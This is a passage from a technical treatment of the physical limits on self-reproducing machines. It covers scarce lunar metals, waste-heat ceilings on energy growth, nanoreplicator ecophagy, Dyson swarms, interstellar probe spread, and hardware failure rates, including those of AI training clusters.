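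The Moon probably has few rich ores of the scarce metals. On Earth, hot water moving through the crust formed many of the copper, zinc and silver deposits, and the Moon has had very little water. *The mineralogical barrier in space* applies Skinner's idea to metals beyond the Earth. On that view, a lunar factory would have to extract its copper from ordinary rock from the start, or do without it.

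Carbon-rich asteroids can supply much of what the Moon lacks. Meteorites from such bodies typically contain 2 to 5 percent carbon, a few tenths of a percent nitrogen or less, and water bound in clay. Extracting a kilogram of carbon takes 20 to 50 kilograms of this rock, hundreds of times less than on the Moon. The rock also contains iron and nickel, but only about 1 percent aluminum. A lunar industry could import carbon and nitrogen from asteroids and reuse them, but even if it recovered 90 percent in each cycle, it would have to import a tenth of its stock every time its products wore out.

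## Heat, sunlight and distance as ceilings on growth

An industry with enough materials still has to power its machines and get rid of their heat. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts (TW) of power. Binder's solar panels could supply 6 petawatts (PW) if they covered all the land on Earth. That is 300 times current use, so power use could double a little over eight times before reaching that limit.

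The table shows how many doublings it takes to get from 20 TW to this ceiling and several others. The last column shows how long those doublings would take at 2.3 percent growth a year, which is close to the historical growth rate of energy use and equals a tenfold increase each century.

| Ceiling | Power | Doublings | Years at 2.3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6 PW | 8.2 | 250 |
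| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 5°C | 7.6 PW | 8.6 | 260 |
| Waste heat that boils away the oceans | 12–26 PW | 9.3–10.3 | 280–310 |
| All sunlight that strikes the Earth | 174 PW | 13 | 390 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 billion PW | 44 | 1,330 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 100 billion Suns | 81 | 2,430 |

If power use doubled every year, it would pass the first three ceilings within about ten years and reach the Sun's whole output in 44 years. Better estimates of the ceilings would hardly change these times, because a ceiling ten times as high would take only 3.3 more years to reach.

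In his 2022 commentary *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy uses a similar progression to show that growth at historical rates cannot last. He also points out that the last step is impossible, because growth of 2.3 percent a year would go from one star to the whole galaxy in 1,100 years, but even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

### How waste heat warms the Earth

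Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Extra heat therefore warms the planet until it again radiates as much as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming ΔT from this balance:

ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

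Here T₀ is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square meter), and A is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, use a simpler rule for small amounts of heat:

ΔT = 114ε,

where ε is the waste heat as a fraction of the 174 PW of sunlight that strikes the Earth.

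By this rule, today's 20 TW warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases trap nearly 70 times as much heat. At 7.6 PW, the rule gives 5 degrees of warming and the longer formula gives 4.4.

Both results are probably too low because they leave out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square meter, which causes around 3 degrees of warming in climate models but 1.2 degrees under the simple rule. If waste heat sets off the same feedbacks, about 3 PW would be enough for 5 degrees of warming, and the ceiling would be only 1.3 doublings closer.

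### Why solar panels add less heat

A fusion or fission plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of its heat adds to what the Earth's surface already receives. Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected into space.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels turn only part of the light into electricity, so the figure is higher. If the ground reflects a fraction A of the light, a panel reflects Aₛ, and the panel's efficiency is η, the extra heat per watt of electricity is roughly

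(A − Aₛ)/η.

A solar panel that reflects 10 percent of sunlight and converts 25 percent to electricity adds one watt of heat for each watt of electricity if it covers desert sand that reflects 35 percent. Over dark forest soil, it adds almost none. A fusion plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add three watts of heat per watt of electricity.

If Binder's panels covered all land and lowered its average reflectivity from 25 to 10 percent, they would supply 6 PW of electricity and add about 3.6 PW of heat, warming the Earth by 2.4 degrees under Hein and Rudelle's rule. Fusion plants that supplied the same electricity would release 18 PW of heat and warm the Earth by about 12 degrees. Satellites that collected sunlight in space and beamed the energy down would also add heat, because most of that light would otherwise have missed the Earth.

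Murphy concludes on his blog Do the Math that an economy cannot avoid the limit on sunlight by switching to nuclear power, because it would then reach the limit on heat. If the heat limit is 5 degrees of warming, the two limits are less than one doubling of energy use apart.

### Three readings of the limit

Murphy, Hein and Rudelle, and a University of Chicago team use similar physics but reach different conclusions about the economy's future.

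Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, but he expects energy use to stop growing much sooner, perhaps within decades. He mainly argues that economic growth must stop soon after physical growth does. If energy use stayed level while the economy kept growing tenfold each century, the share of the economy spent on energy, food and materials would fall from half to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Murphy finds it absurd that goods everyone needs, in limited supply, could become almost free.

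Hein and Rudelle estimate how large the economy could become. They find that from 1960 to 2015 world output grew as energy production to the power of 1.48, so doubling energy production went with 2.8 times the output. They assume that this relationship will hold for centuries and that growth becomes impossible once the Earth is 7 degrees warmer than before industrialization. They treat solar and wind power as adding no heat, but limit them to between 23 and 114 TW because people need most of the land for other purposes.

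| Greenhouse warming | New energy source | Largest economy (2017 = 1) | Year reached at 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | none | 1.3 | 2030 |
| 2°C | none | 14 | 2151 |
| 5°C | fusion or space solar | 1,784 | 2395 |
| 2°C | fusion or space solar | 7,003 | 2464 |

The last row allows an economy 500 times as large as the second but delays the limit by only about three centuries. Blocking some sunlight would not help for long either. Hein and Rudelle estimate that blocking 2 percent of the Earth's sunlight would take a swarm of space mirrors weighing about 10 million tons. In the third scenario, this shade would triple the maximum size of the economy, adding less than a century of growth.

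*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot, Malani and Boulanouar, 2025) replaces Murphy's boiling point with the runaway greenhouse, where a planet can no longer radiate heat fast enough to keep its oceans from evaporating. In climate models, this happens when the Earth receives 10 to 21 percent more sunlight than it does now. Waste heat would match that increase in about 300 years at 2.3 percent annual growth, which roughly supports Murphy on the physics.

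They disagree about economics. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54 percent a year and income per person by 1.73 percent, while economic output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent. Energy use therefore grew by 2.07 percent a year (1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2). If the population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would rise by 0.53 percent a year. Abbot and colleagues put the heat limit 1,500 to 2,000 years away in that case, though their formula gives about 1,300 to 1,400. If income growth also slowed to 1.2 percent, energy use would stop rising.

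They then model how research raises productivity, and the results depend heavily on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The economy reaches the heat limit in less than 100 years with one plausible value and never reaches it with another. This is good evidence that nobody can predict when an economy measured in dollars would reach the limit. Abbot and colleagues object that Murphy applies physical arguments to economic value, which isn't a physical quantity, since a new medicine can be worth a great deal and take almost no energy to make.

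That objection hardly applies to self-reproducing machines, because a thousand copies of a factory use a thousand times as much energy as one, whatever their products are worth. More efficient designs would postpone the limit, but halving the energy each factory uses would allow only one more doubling. Abbot and colleagues make the same point about people. Each human body gives off about 100 watts, so a population growing 1 percent a year would reach the heat limit in 1,400 years from body heat alone.

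### Replicators that feed on living things

Some writers have worried that machines too small to see could turn plants and animals into more such machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. He calculated that its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they never ran out of materials.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas examined what would limit how quickly self-reproducing machines could spread by eating the environment ("ecophagy"), including the elements and energy they would need and the heat they would release. He assumed that making each kilogram of new machines takes about 100 megajoules. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 degrees would need some 20 months to consume all living things. Faster replicators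 would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner.

These figures agree reasonably well with Hein and Rudelle's rule, which equates 4 degrees with about 6 PW. Over 20 months, that much power would supply enough energy to make 3 trillion tons of replicators, more than the roughly 2 trillion tons that all living things weigh, including their water.

Heat would not by itself stop replicators as fast as Drexler's. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, they would release 6 petawatts by the time they weighed about 90 million tons. They could then match the weight of all living things in another 15 doublings, or about four hours. But each kilogram would give off 69 kilowatts, as much as dozens of electric heaters, so even a small patch would be conspicuous and would have to spread out thinly to avoid overheating. Fuel would also limit growth. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter yields about 20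 megajoules, so the replicators would have to burn five kilograms for each kilogram they built, or find another source of energy.

Freitas's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect that people would detect the replicators early than to expect that they could then stop them.

### Taking Mercury apart

Industry in space avoids the Earth's heat limit and can collect far more sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that orbits the Sun and captures most of its light. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-reproduction, and to automate any task that they can perform. If so, a project can be any size, given enough energy, equipment and time to build more equipment.

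The scheme uses a feedback loop in which solar collectors power machines that mine Mercury and launch the material into space. Factories turn the material into more collectors, which send power back to the planet so that the machines can launch more. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong assumes that half of Mercury's mass is usable, mainly as iron and iron oxide. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, this material would form a layer about half a millimeter thick, which is enough because most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that focus light onto a smaller number of power plants.

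Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years if the mined material were used to build more solar collectors to power the work. They assume that the process starts with one square kilometer of collectors, that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and that a tenth of that power is used to launch material. They also assume that five years pass between mining the material and switching on the collectors made from it.

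A rough calculation suggests that construction delays limit the swarm's growth far more than launch energy does. Each square meter of the finished layer weighs 3.9 kilograms and receives about 9,100 watts of sunlight, of which 300 watts go into launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so a collector can launch its own weight in 32 hours. Without delays, the swarm could double in less than a day. With a construction delay τ of five years and a machine productivity a of about 270 a year, the equation g = a·e^(−gτ) gives a growth rate g of only 1.1 a year, so the swarm doubles every seven and a half months. Growing from one square kilometer to a complete sphere takes 55 doublings, or about 35 years. The last material leaves Mercury five years before the sphere is complete, after about 30 years, which is close to the published 31 years.

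Doubling the collectors' efficiency would save only a little over three years. Cutting the delay to one year would shorten the whole project to about eight years. The project's 31-year length therefore depends mostly on how fast robots can turn rock into working power plants, which no one has done in space.

In a forum thread started by tmazanec1 (2015), *Intergalactic colonization and the Fermi Paradox*, a reader noted that most of the project's work would fall in the last year and would cause logistical problems. At a growth rate of 1.1, about two-thirds of Mercury's mass would leave in that year.

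Heat is a more serious difficulty. Lifting that much material in a year takes around 3 × 10²² watts. If only a tenth as much energy became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach more than 5,000 kelvin to radiate it away, nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun. With a surface at 1,000 kelvin and the same losses, lifting the material would take over a thousand years.

Engineers could also remove some of the heat by processing the material in orbit and by letting the rock carry heat away. A kilogram of rock that leaves the planet 1,000 degrees hotter than it began takes about one megajoule with it, while lifting it requires an average of 5.4 megajoules. The short timescale is possible only if the launchers waste very little energy and nearly all the energy they do waste leaves with the cargo.

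The collectors in the finished swarm would have to avoid colliding with one another. The swarm would also have completed the 44 doublings in power possible with the Sun, so any further growth would require other stars.

### Why growth slows with distance

Machines that have used up the materials around them must travel to find more. Suppose they spread outward from one point at speed v, through space in which materials are evenly distributed. After a while they occupy a sphere of radius R, with volume V = (4/3)πR³. The surface moves outward at speed v, so the volume grows by 4πR²v a year. Dividing by the volume gives its growth rate:

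4πR²v / (4/3)πR³ = 3v/R.

Once the machines have filled a sphere of radius R, the maximum growth rate of their number falls as R increases, however quickly each machine can copy itself.

Yearly doubling requires a growth rate of 0.69 per year. For machines spreading at half the speed of light, 3v/R falls to 0.69 when the radius is 2.2 light-years, about half the distance to the nearest star. At the same speed and a radius of 50 light-years, the growth rate is at most 3 percent a year, and doubling takes at least 23 years. Machines moving at the speed of light could keep doubling yearly only out to 4.3 light-years.

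Growth slows even more in the galaxy as a whole. The Milky Way's disk is about 1,000 light-years thick, so machines that had spread beyond that distance would mostly have to expand along the disk. Their growth rate would then be 2v/R, where v is the speed of expansion and R is the radius of the region they occupy. At half the speed of light and a radius of 10,000 light-years, doubling would take about 7,000 years. The hexagonal factories discussed earlier have the same problem on a flat surface, but they can leave gaps for the inner units, while no arrangement of probes can shorten the distance to fresh stars.

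A civilization can reduce the number of copying stages by sending many probes directly from home. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy output could launch probes toward every galaxy within reach. They assume that each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, with 500 tons as a cautious upper limit. This plan allows colonies to grow in many places at once, but each colony can start only when a probe arrives.

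### Copying from interstellar gas

Probes might not need to reach a planet before copying themselves if they could gather material on the way. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, considers tiny probes that sweep up gas while flying through a cloud. The time to collect enough for a copy is proportional to the probe's radius, because a probe twice as wide sweeps up four times as much gas but needs eight times as much material. This rules out large machines. The paper gives 6.2 years for a probe with a radius of a ten-thousandth of a millimeter moving at 1 percent of the speed of light, but its own formula gives about 30 hours for hydrogen gas.

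Osmanov and Berezhiani (2021), in *Prospects of SETI by small size optical telescopes*, give more consistent figures. A probe with a radius of a tenth of a millimeter, flying at 5 percent of the speed of light through a cloud with 10,000 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimeter, collects its own mass in 0.74 years. The gas also slows the probe. If the probe burns about 70 percent of the collected hydrogen in a fusion engine to keep its speed, making a copy takes about 2.5 years.

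The probe would cross 3.3 light-years of the cloud in 65 years, long enough for 26 doublings. Osmanov and Berezhiani note that exponential growth must end at the edge of the cloud, where new probes have to travel farther to find material. Most of interstellar space is far emptier than the cloud, and with one atom per cubic centimeter, copying would take 10,000 times as long.

The estimate covers only how fast a probe can gather mass, which is a small part of making a copy. It assumes the probe is as dense as graphene, a form of carbon, but the gas is mostly hydrogen. For clouds that contain carbon monoxide, Osmanov and Berezhiani give about 150 years at the same density of molecules. Nobody has shown how a fusion engine could fit inside a speck this small, let alone the equipment to build another probe.

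### Would probes consume the galaxy?

In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler reasoned that an advanced civilization would send a few self-reproducing probes to nearby stars, where they would build copies and send them on. Such probes could explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years. Since the galaxy is about 10 billion years old and no probes are here, Tipler concluded that no such civilization exists.

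Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that self-reproducing probes, if they multiplied without limit, would eventually turn most of the galaxy's mass into copies of themselves. They concluded that a sensible civilization would see the danger and refuse to build them, so the absence of probes is no evidence that civilizations are absent.

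Travel between stars would make growth slower than in Sagan and Newman's reply, but it would not remove the danger. Armstrong and Sandberg quote figures from an early design by Freitas for a 500-ton probe that needs 500 years to copy itself. If its descendants kept doubling at that rate, their mass would equal that of all the galaxy's stars after about 118 doublings, or 59,000 years. This is impossible, because they could not even cross the galaxy in that time. But if each probe flew 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light and then stopped for 500 years to make copies, each stage would take 600 years, and the frontier would cross the galaxy in about 6 million years. Even if the machines then used only planets and asteroids, they could consume nearly all of them in a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

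Tipler's probes would not have to multiply this way. About 38 doublings would produce enough probes to put one at each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, and the designers could program each probe to stop after a few copies. Whether later generations would still stop depends on how accurately the probes copy their programs.

Sagan and Newman's explanation also depends on a strong assumption, that every civilization able to build the probes decides against it or that others destroy the probes in time. A single exception more than a few million years ago could have filled the galaxy with probes. Tipler's argument assumes just as much, that at least one civilization would have wanted to send probes and that its machines would have kept working through every stage of the journey.

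## How hardware wears out and how often large machines fail

In the growth equation g = b − d, a fixed fraction d of machines wears out each year. In practice, a machine's chance of failing depends on its age, how hard it works, how hot it runs and how many parts it has.

### Early defects, random failures and wear-out

Engineers divide the life of many products into three phases. At first the failure rate is high but falling, because parts with manufacturing defects, such as a cracked solder joint, fail early. The rate then stays low and roughly constant, and most failures come from chance events such as voltage surges. Finally, the rate rises as parts wear out. Engineers call the graph of failure rate against age the bathtub curve because of its shape, although not every product follows it.

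In the middle phase, parts follow the exponential law. If the failure rate is λ, the fraction still working after a time t is

e^(−λt),

and the average life is 1/λ. Parts that fail at a rate of 0.05 a year last 20 years on average, but about 10 percent of them fail in the first two years and 37 percent are still working after 20. Age makes no difference under this law. A ten-year-old part is as likely to survive the next year as a new one, so replacing it early achieves nothing.

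The Weibull law covers all three phases. The fraction still working is

e^(−(t/η)^β),

where η is the time by which 63 percent of the parts have failed. The failure rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. The table shows how many parts have failed when η is 20 years.

| Age | Early defects (β = 0.5) | Random failures (β = 1) | Wear-out (β = 3) |
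|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 years | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 40 years | 76% | 86% | 99.97% |

A mean time between failures can be misleading if it is measured on young machines. Roughly one in a thousand young adults dies each year, which corresponds to a mean time between failures of 1,000 years, but nobody lives that long. Similarly, a chip with a mean time between failures of a million hours will not necessarily last 114 years.

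Early defects matter most in a fast-growing population, where many of the machines are new. Manufacturers often run new products before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory, a practice called burn-in. According to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*, the robot maker Figure puts each new humanoid through more than 80 tests, including thousands of squats. Figure reports that just over 80 percent of its robots pass final inspection. If a self-reproducing factory had the same pass rate and scrapped the copies that failed, its copying rate b would be almost a fifth lower.

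New designs have early problems too. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on a new type of AI chip, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that using a brand-new cluster made faulty chips more likely. These problems decline as engineers find the causes. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that after Meta began using AMD's MI350X chips, the rate of training failures fell by more than half from its peak as engineers fixed new kinds of fault. Machines that copied a proven design would avoid most of these problems, but every change to the design could introduce new faults.

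### How parts wear out

Metal parts that bend or carry a changing load suffer from fatigue. Each cycle of loading lengthens tiny cracks, until one of them breaks the part. Ball bearings fail this way even when they are clean and well lubricated, because the balls press on the same track millions of times. Engineers estimate a bearing's life with the formula

L₁₀ = (C/P)³,

where L₁₀ is the number of revolutions, in millions, that 90 percent of the bearings survive. P is the load, and C is the bearing's rated capacity. A bearing that carries a tenth of its rated capacity lasts 1,000 million revolutions, or about 15 months of continuous running at 1,500 revolutions a minute. With half that load, it lasts eight times as long, or ten years.

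A bearing's life increases with the cube of its load capacity, so a bearing with only 26 percent more capacity lasts twice as long under the same load. Designers can therefore often gain a lot of life with a little extra material. Binder instead accepted a shorter life to save energy in his one-year power system.

Metal corrodes where it meets oxygen, water or salt, and heat usually speeds this up. Machines on the Moon would hardly rust, but many liquid lubricants evaporate in a vacuum, and sharp lunar dust would wear down seals and bearings.

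Batteries age even when idle. In a lithium-ion battery, side reactions slowly use up the lithium that carries the charge, faster when the battery is hot. Charging and discharging also make the electrodes swell and shrink until they crack. A battery that can withstand 1,000 full cycles lasts almost three years at one cycle a day but only about eight months at four, so a robot that works around the clock wears out its batteries quickly.

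Radiation causes temporary and permanent faults. A single fast particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory without damaging the chip, and rewriting the bit corrects the error. Over time, radiation also knocks atoms out of place and traps charge in insulating layers. This damage weakens solar cells and can make transistors stop switching properly.

Chips also wear out from the current that runs through them. In a process called electromigration, moving electrons push metal atoms along a chip's tiny wires, until a gap opens in one place or the displaced metal touches a neighboring wire. The engineer James Black found a formula for the typical time to failure in the late 1960s:

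t = A J^(−n) e^(E/(k_B T)).

Here J is the current per unit area of the wire, T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A depends on the wire's material and shape, n is usually between 1 and 2, and E is the energy an atom needs to move. If n is 2, halving the current makes the wire last four times as long. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, cooling the wire from 105°C to 85°C makes it last nearly five times as long. Doing both makes it last about 19 times as long.

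Cooling is harder in space, where machines can lose heat only by radiating it. Running the machines more slowly would help, but they would take longer to copy themselves.

### Why a machine with many parts fails often

Suppose a machine has N parts, each with a failure rate λ, and stops if any of them fails. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them are still working after a time t is e^(−λt) multiplied by itself N times, or

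e^(−Nλt).

This is the exponential law with a failure rate of Nλ, so the machine fails N times as often as one part. If the parts have different failure rates, the machine's rate is their sum.

The NASA team's lunar factory has about a million parts. If each part lasted 100 years on average and the factory needed all of them to run, it would stop about every 53 minutes. For the factory to average a year between failures, the parts would have to last an average of a million years. This is the worst case, because a real factory could keep running with some broken parts, but people or machines would still have to replace them.

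If parts fail through wear instead of at random, a new machine fails much less often at first. With N identical new parts that follow the Weibull law, the first failure comes N^(1/β) times sooner than the average part fails. For a million parts and β = 3, that is 100 times sooner, compared with a million times sooner for random failures, so the new lunar factory would run for about a year before its first failure. Failures would become more frequent as the parts aged. Once repairs had given the factory parts of many different ages, one would fail every 53 minutes on average, the same rate as with random failures. A short trial of a new factory would therefore be a poor guide to its later need for repairs.

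### Failures in AI training clusters

The best-documented machines that need all their parts working at once are the clusters that train AI models. Each chip, called a GPU, does part of a calculation and exchanges results with the others at every step. In the usual arrangement, one failed chip stops the whole cluster. The operators then restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work, and lose any work done after it was saved.

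Meta published figures for one such cluster in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The cluster had up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Over 54 days, training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, the GPUs' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (Meta's table gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent.) The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

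The rate per chip is

419 / (16,384 × 54 days) = 0.00047 a day,

or 0.17 a year. A single chip, together with its share of servers, cables and software, would thus have caused an interruption about once in 5.8 years. That is respectable for one computer. The cluster stopped so often because it needed more than 16,000 chips to work at the same time.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested whether failure rates add up across chips. They used 11 months of data on about 4 million jobs from two Meta clusters with 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Jobs on 8 chips ran for 47.7 days on average before a failure. Adding the rates predicts 8.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips, and the measured figure was 7.9 hours. The predictions matched the data well for jobs on 32 to 4,096 chips.

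λ was also far from constant in their data. In the larger cluster, the monthly average varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. A driver bug caused many of the failures in one period, and a few servers with bad network links caused many in another. New checks sometimes raised the apparent rate because they detected faults that had gone unnoticed. Over the whole period, servers in the larger cluster failed nearly three times as often as those in the smaller one, and operators replaced GPUs there about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may be the reason, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the effects of load and heat on chips.

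### Newer chips and larger clusters

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. The causes differ from those in the Llama 3 cluster.

| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 chips | Later job, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
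| Devices on the server's internal data bus | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Other | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

Faulty GPUs had been the leading cause of failures until Meta fixed specific faults and began to isolate malfunctioning chips more aggressively. Memory then became the leading cause. Reliability improved, but this took continuous work by engineers, which a self-reproducing system would have to do for itself.

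The same shift toward memory faults appears outside Meta. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 A100 chips for 895 days and 608 H100 chips for 146 days at an American supercomputing center. The newer H100s had far fewer faults in their control hardware and in the links between chips. But uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent in an H100 as in an A100, occurring about once in 10 years instead of once in 32. Most of the difference arises because an H100 has 2.4 times as much memory in which errors can occur. Per gigabyte, the error rate was only about a third higher. The memory comparisons are based on 24 errors in the H100s and 34 in the A100s.

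Lablup, which makes software for managing such clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers containing 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The sample is small, but it shows how unevenly failures can be distributed. Operators often withdrew suspect servers from large jobs, and three of the 63 accounted for more than half of these withdrawals. Some of the servers still worked but had become slow, which delays every other chip in the job. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which slow components affected 59 percent of large jobs and delayed them by about a third on average.

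The next table puts the clusters on a common scale. It assumes eight chips per server throughout.

| Cluster | Chips | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 16,000 A100 | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Smaller research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 8,000 A100 | 2.3 | 10 hours |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 H100 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
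| Later Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Largest Meta cluster (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 6.4 | 18 minutes |
| B200 cluster (Lablup) | 504 B200 | 4.9 | 3.2 days |

The studies define failures differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the failure rate per server varies by less than a factor of three and shows no clear improvement across chip generations. The time between failures ranges from days to minutes, mainly because the clusters differ in size.

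Adding failure rates may even underestimate how often the largest cluster fails. At the rate per server in the 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip cluster would have a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes. One possible reason is that a cluster this large spans several buildings and needs more network equipment per chip. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, network links that each last five years on average would alone cause the first failure within half an hour.

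At this size, restarting the whole cluster takes about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, it would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the chips into groups that can keep working while one group restarts. The chips failed as often as before, but the pause fell to 3 minutes and useful time rose to 80 percent.

Interruptions rarely involve a permanent chip failure. Cui and colleagues counted more than 16,000 serious errors, but the center replaced only six GPUs, or about one for every 220 years of chip operation. Most of the errors were transient, came from software, or went away after a reset. Other clusters have needed more repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the supplier. Neither figure shows how long chips take to wear out, because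 such studies cover a few years at most and companies usually replace chips with faster ones before wear becomes a problem.

### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result without any error signal, which makes it harder to notice than a dead chip. Chips have codes that detect and correct many memory errors, but these codes do not catch every mistake made during a calculation.

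*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that such an event occurred every one to two weeks. Both figures are probably too low, because undetected errors can't be counted.

Silent data corruption usually comes from a hidden defect in a particular chip. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that such a defect may produce errors only under certain conditions, or only after years of stress. In the 32,000-chip job, Meta traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. Finding the faulty servers took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring numbers out of the model's 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now looks for such servers by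 running the same calculation several times and comparing the results.

The harm depends on where the error occurs. *TrainSDC* reports experiments that deliberately introduced faults during training. Some errors faded as training continued, while others left lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes similar tests on small models, in which a fault in one place could disrupt all of training.

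*LLM-PRISM* (2026) links the growing prevalence of silent corruption to smaller transistors and more complex chips, so the problem may get worse. Silent corruption in a factory controller could cause it to cut thousands of parts to the wrong size before an inspection found the error. This risk is another argument for giving self-reproducing machines older, coarser chips, which are also easier to make.

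### Machines with moving parts

Robots have the same electronic faults as other computers, and their joints, cables and batteries also wear out. To estimate how many industrial robots are in use, the International Federation of Robotics assumes that each stays in service for 12 years. This is an accounting rule, not a measured lifetime, and it covers robots that people maintain. A robot that works two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, runs for about 50,000 hours in 12 years. Running day and night, as in Binder's fastest economies, it would reach the same total in less than six years.

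Failure rates add up quickly in humanoids because they have so many joints. Makers of the compact gears in robot joints typically advertise that 90 percent will survive 7,000 to 10,000 hours at the rated load. If a robot needs all 20 of its gears to work, and each has a 90 percent chance of surviving 7,000 hours, the chance that none fails in that time (less than ten months of continuous work) is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Gear life, like bearing life, is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so the same gears would last eight times as long at half the rated load. Heavier gears could run at a smaller fraction of their rated load, but the robot would have to carry the extra weight.

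Published data on humanoids at work cover much shorter periods. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) describes a Figure robot that handled sheet metal at a BMW plant for 1,250 hours over eleven months, and calls this one of the best-documented cases in the industry. That averages less than four hours a day, and the total equals 52 days of continuous operation. Even if a single robot had worked all those hours without failing, that would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the mean time between failures was above about 420 hours. It would give no information about wear after 10,000 hours.

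If robots last 50,000 hours, an industry that ran them continuously would have to replace about 18 percent of them each year. An industry that can build 80 new robots a year for every 100 it has could build enough replacements. If it stopped building robots and could not repair the old ones, most would wear out within about six years.

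## How a system can outlive its parts

A group of robots can keep a job going longer than any one of them lasts, because when one breaks down, another can take over. Engineers call this redundancy. Without repair, redundancy lengthens a system's life much less than one might expect.

### Spares without repair

Suppose n identical units run side by side, and the system works as long as one of them does. Each unit fails at random at a rate λ, so it lasts 1/λ on average. With n units running, the first failure comes after 1/(nλ) on average. The next takes a further 1/((n − 1)λ), and so on, until the last unit fails after another 1/λ. The mean life of the system is the sum of these waits:

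(1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

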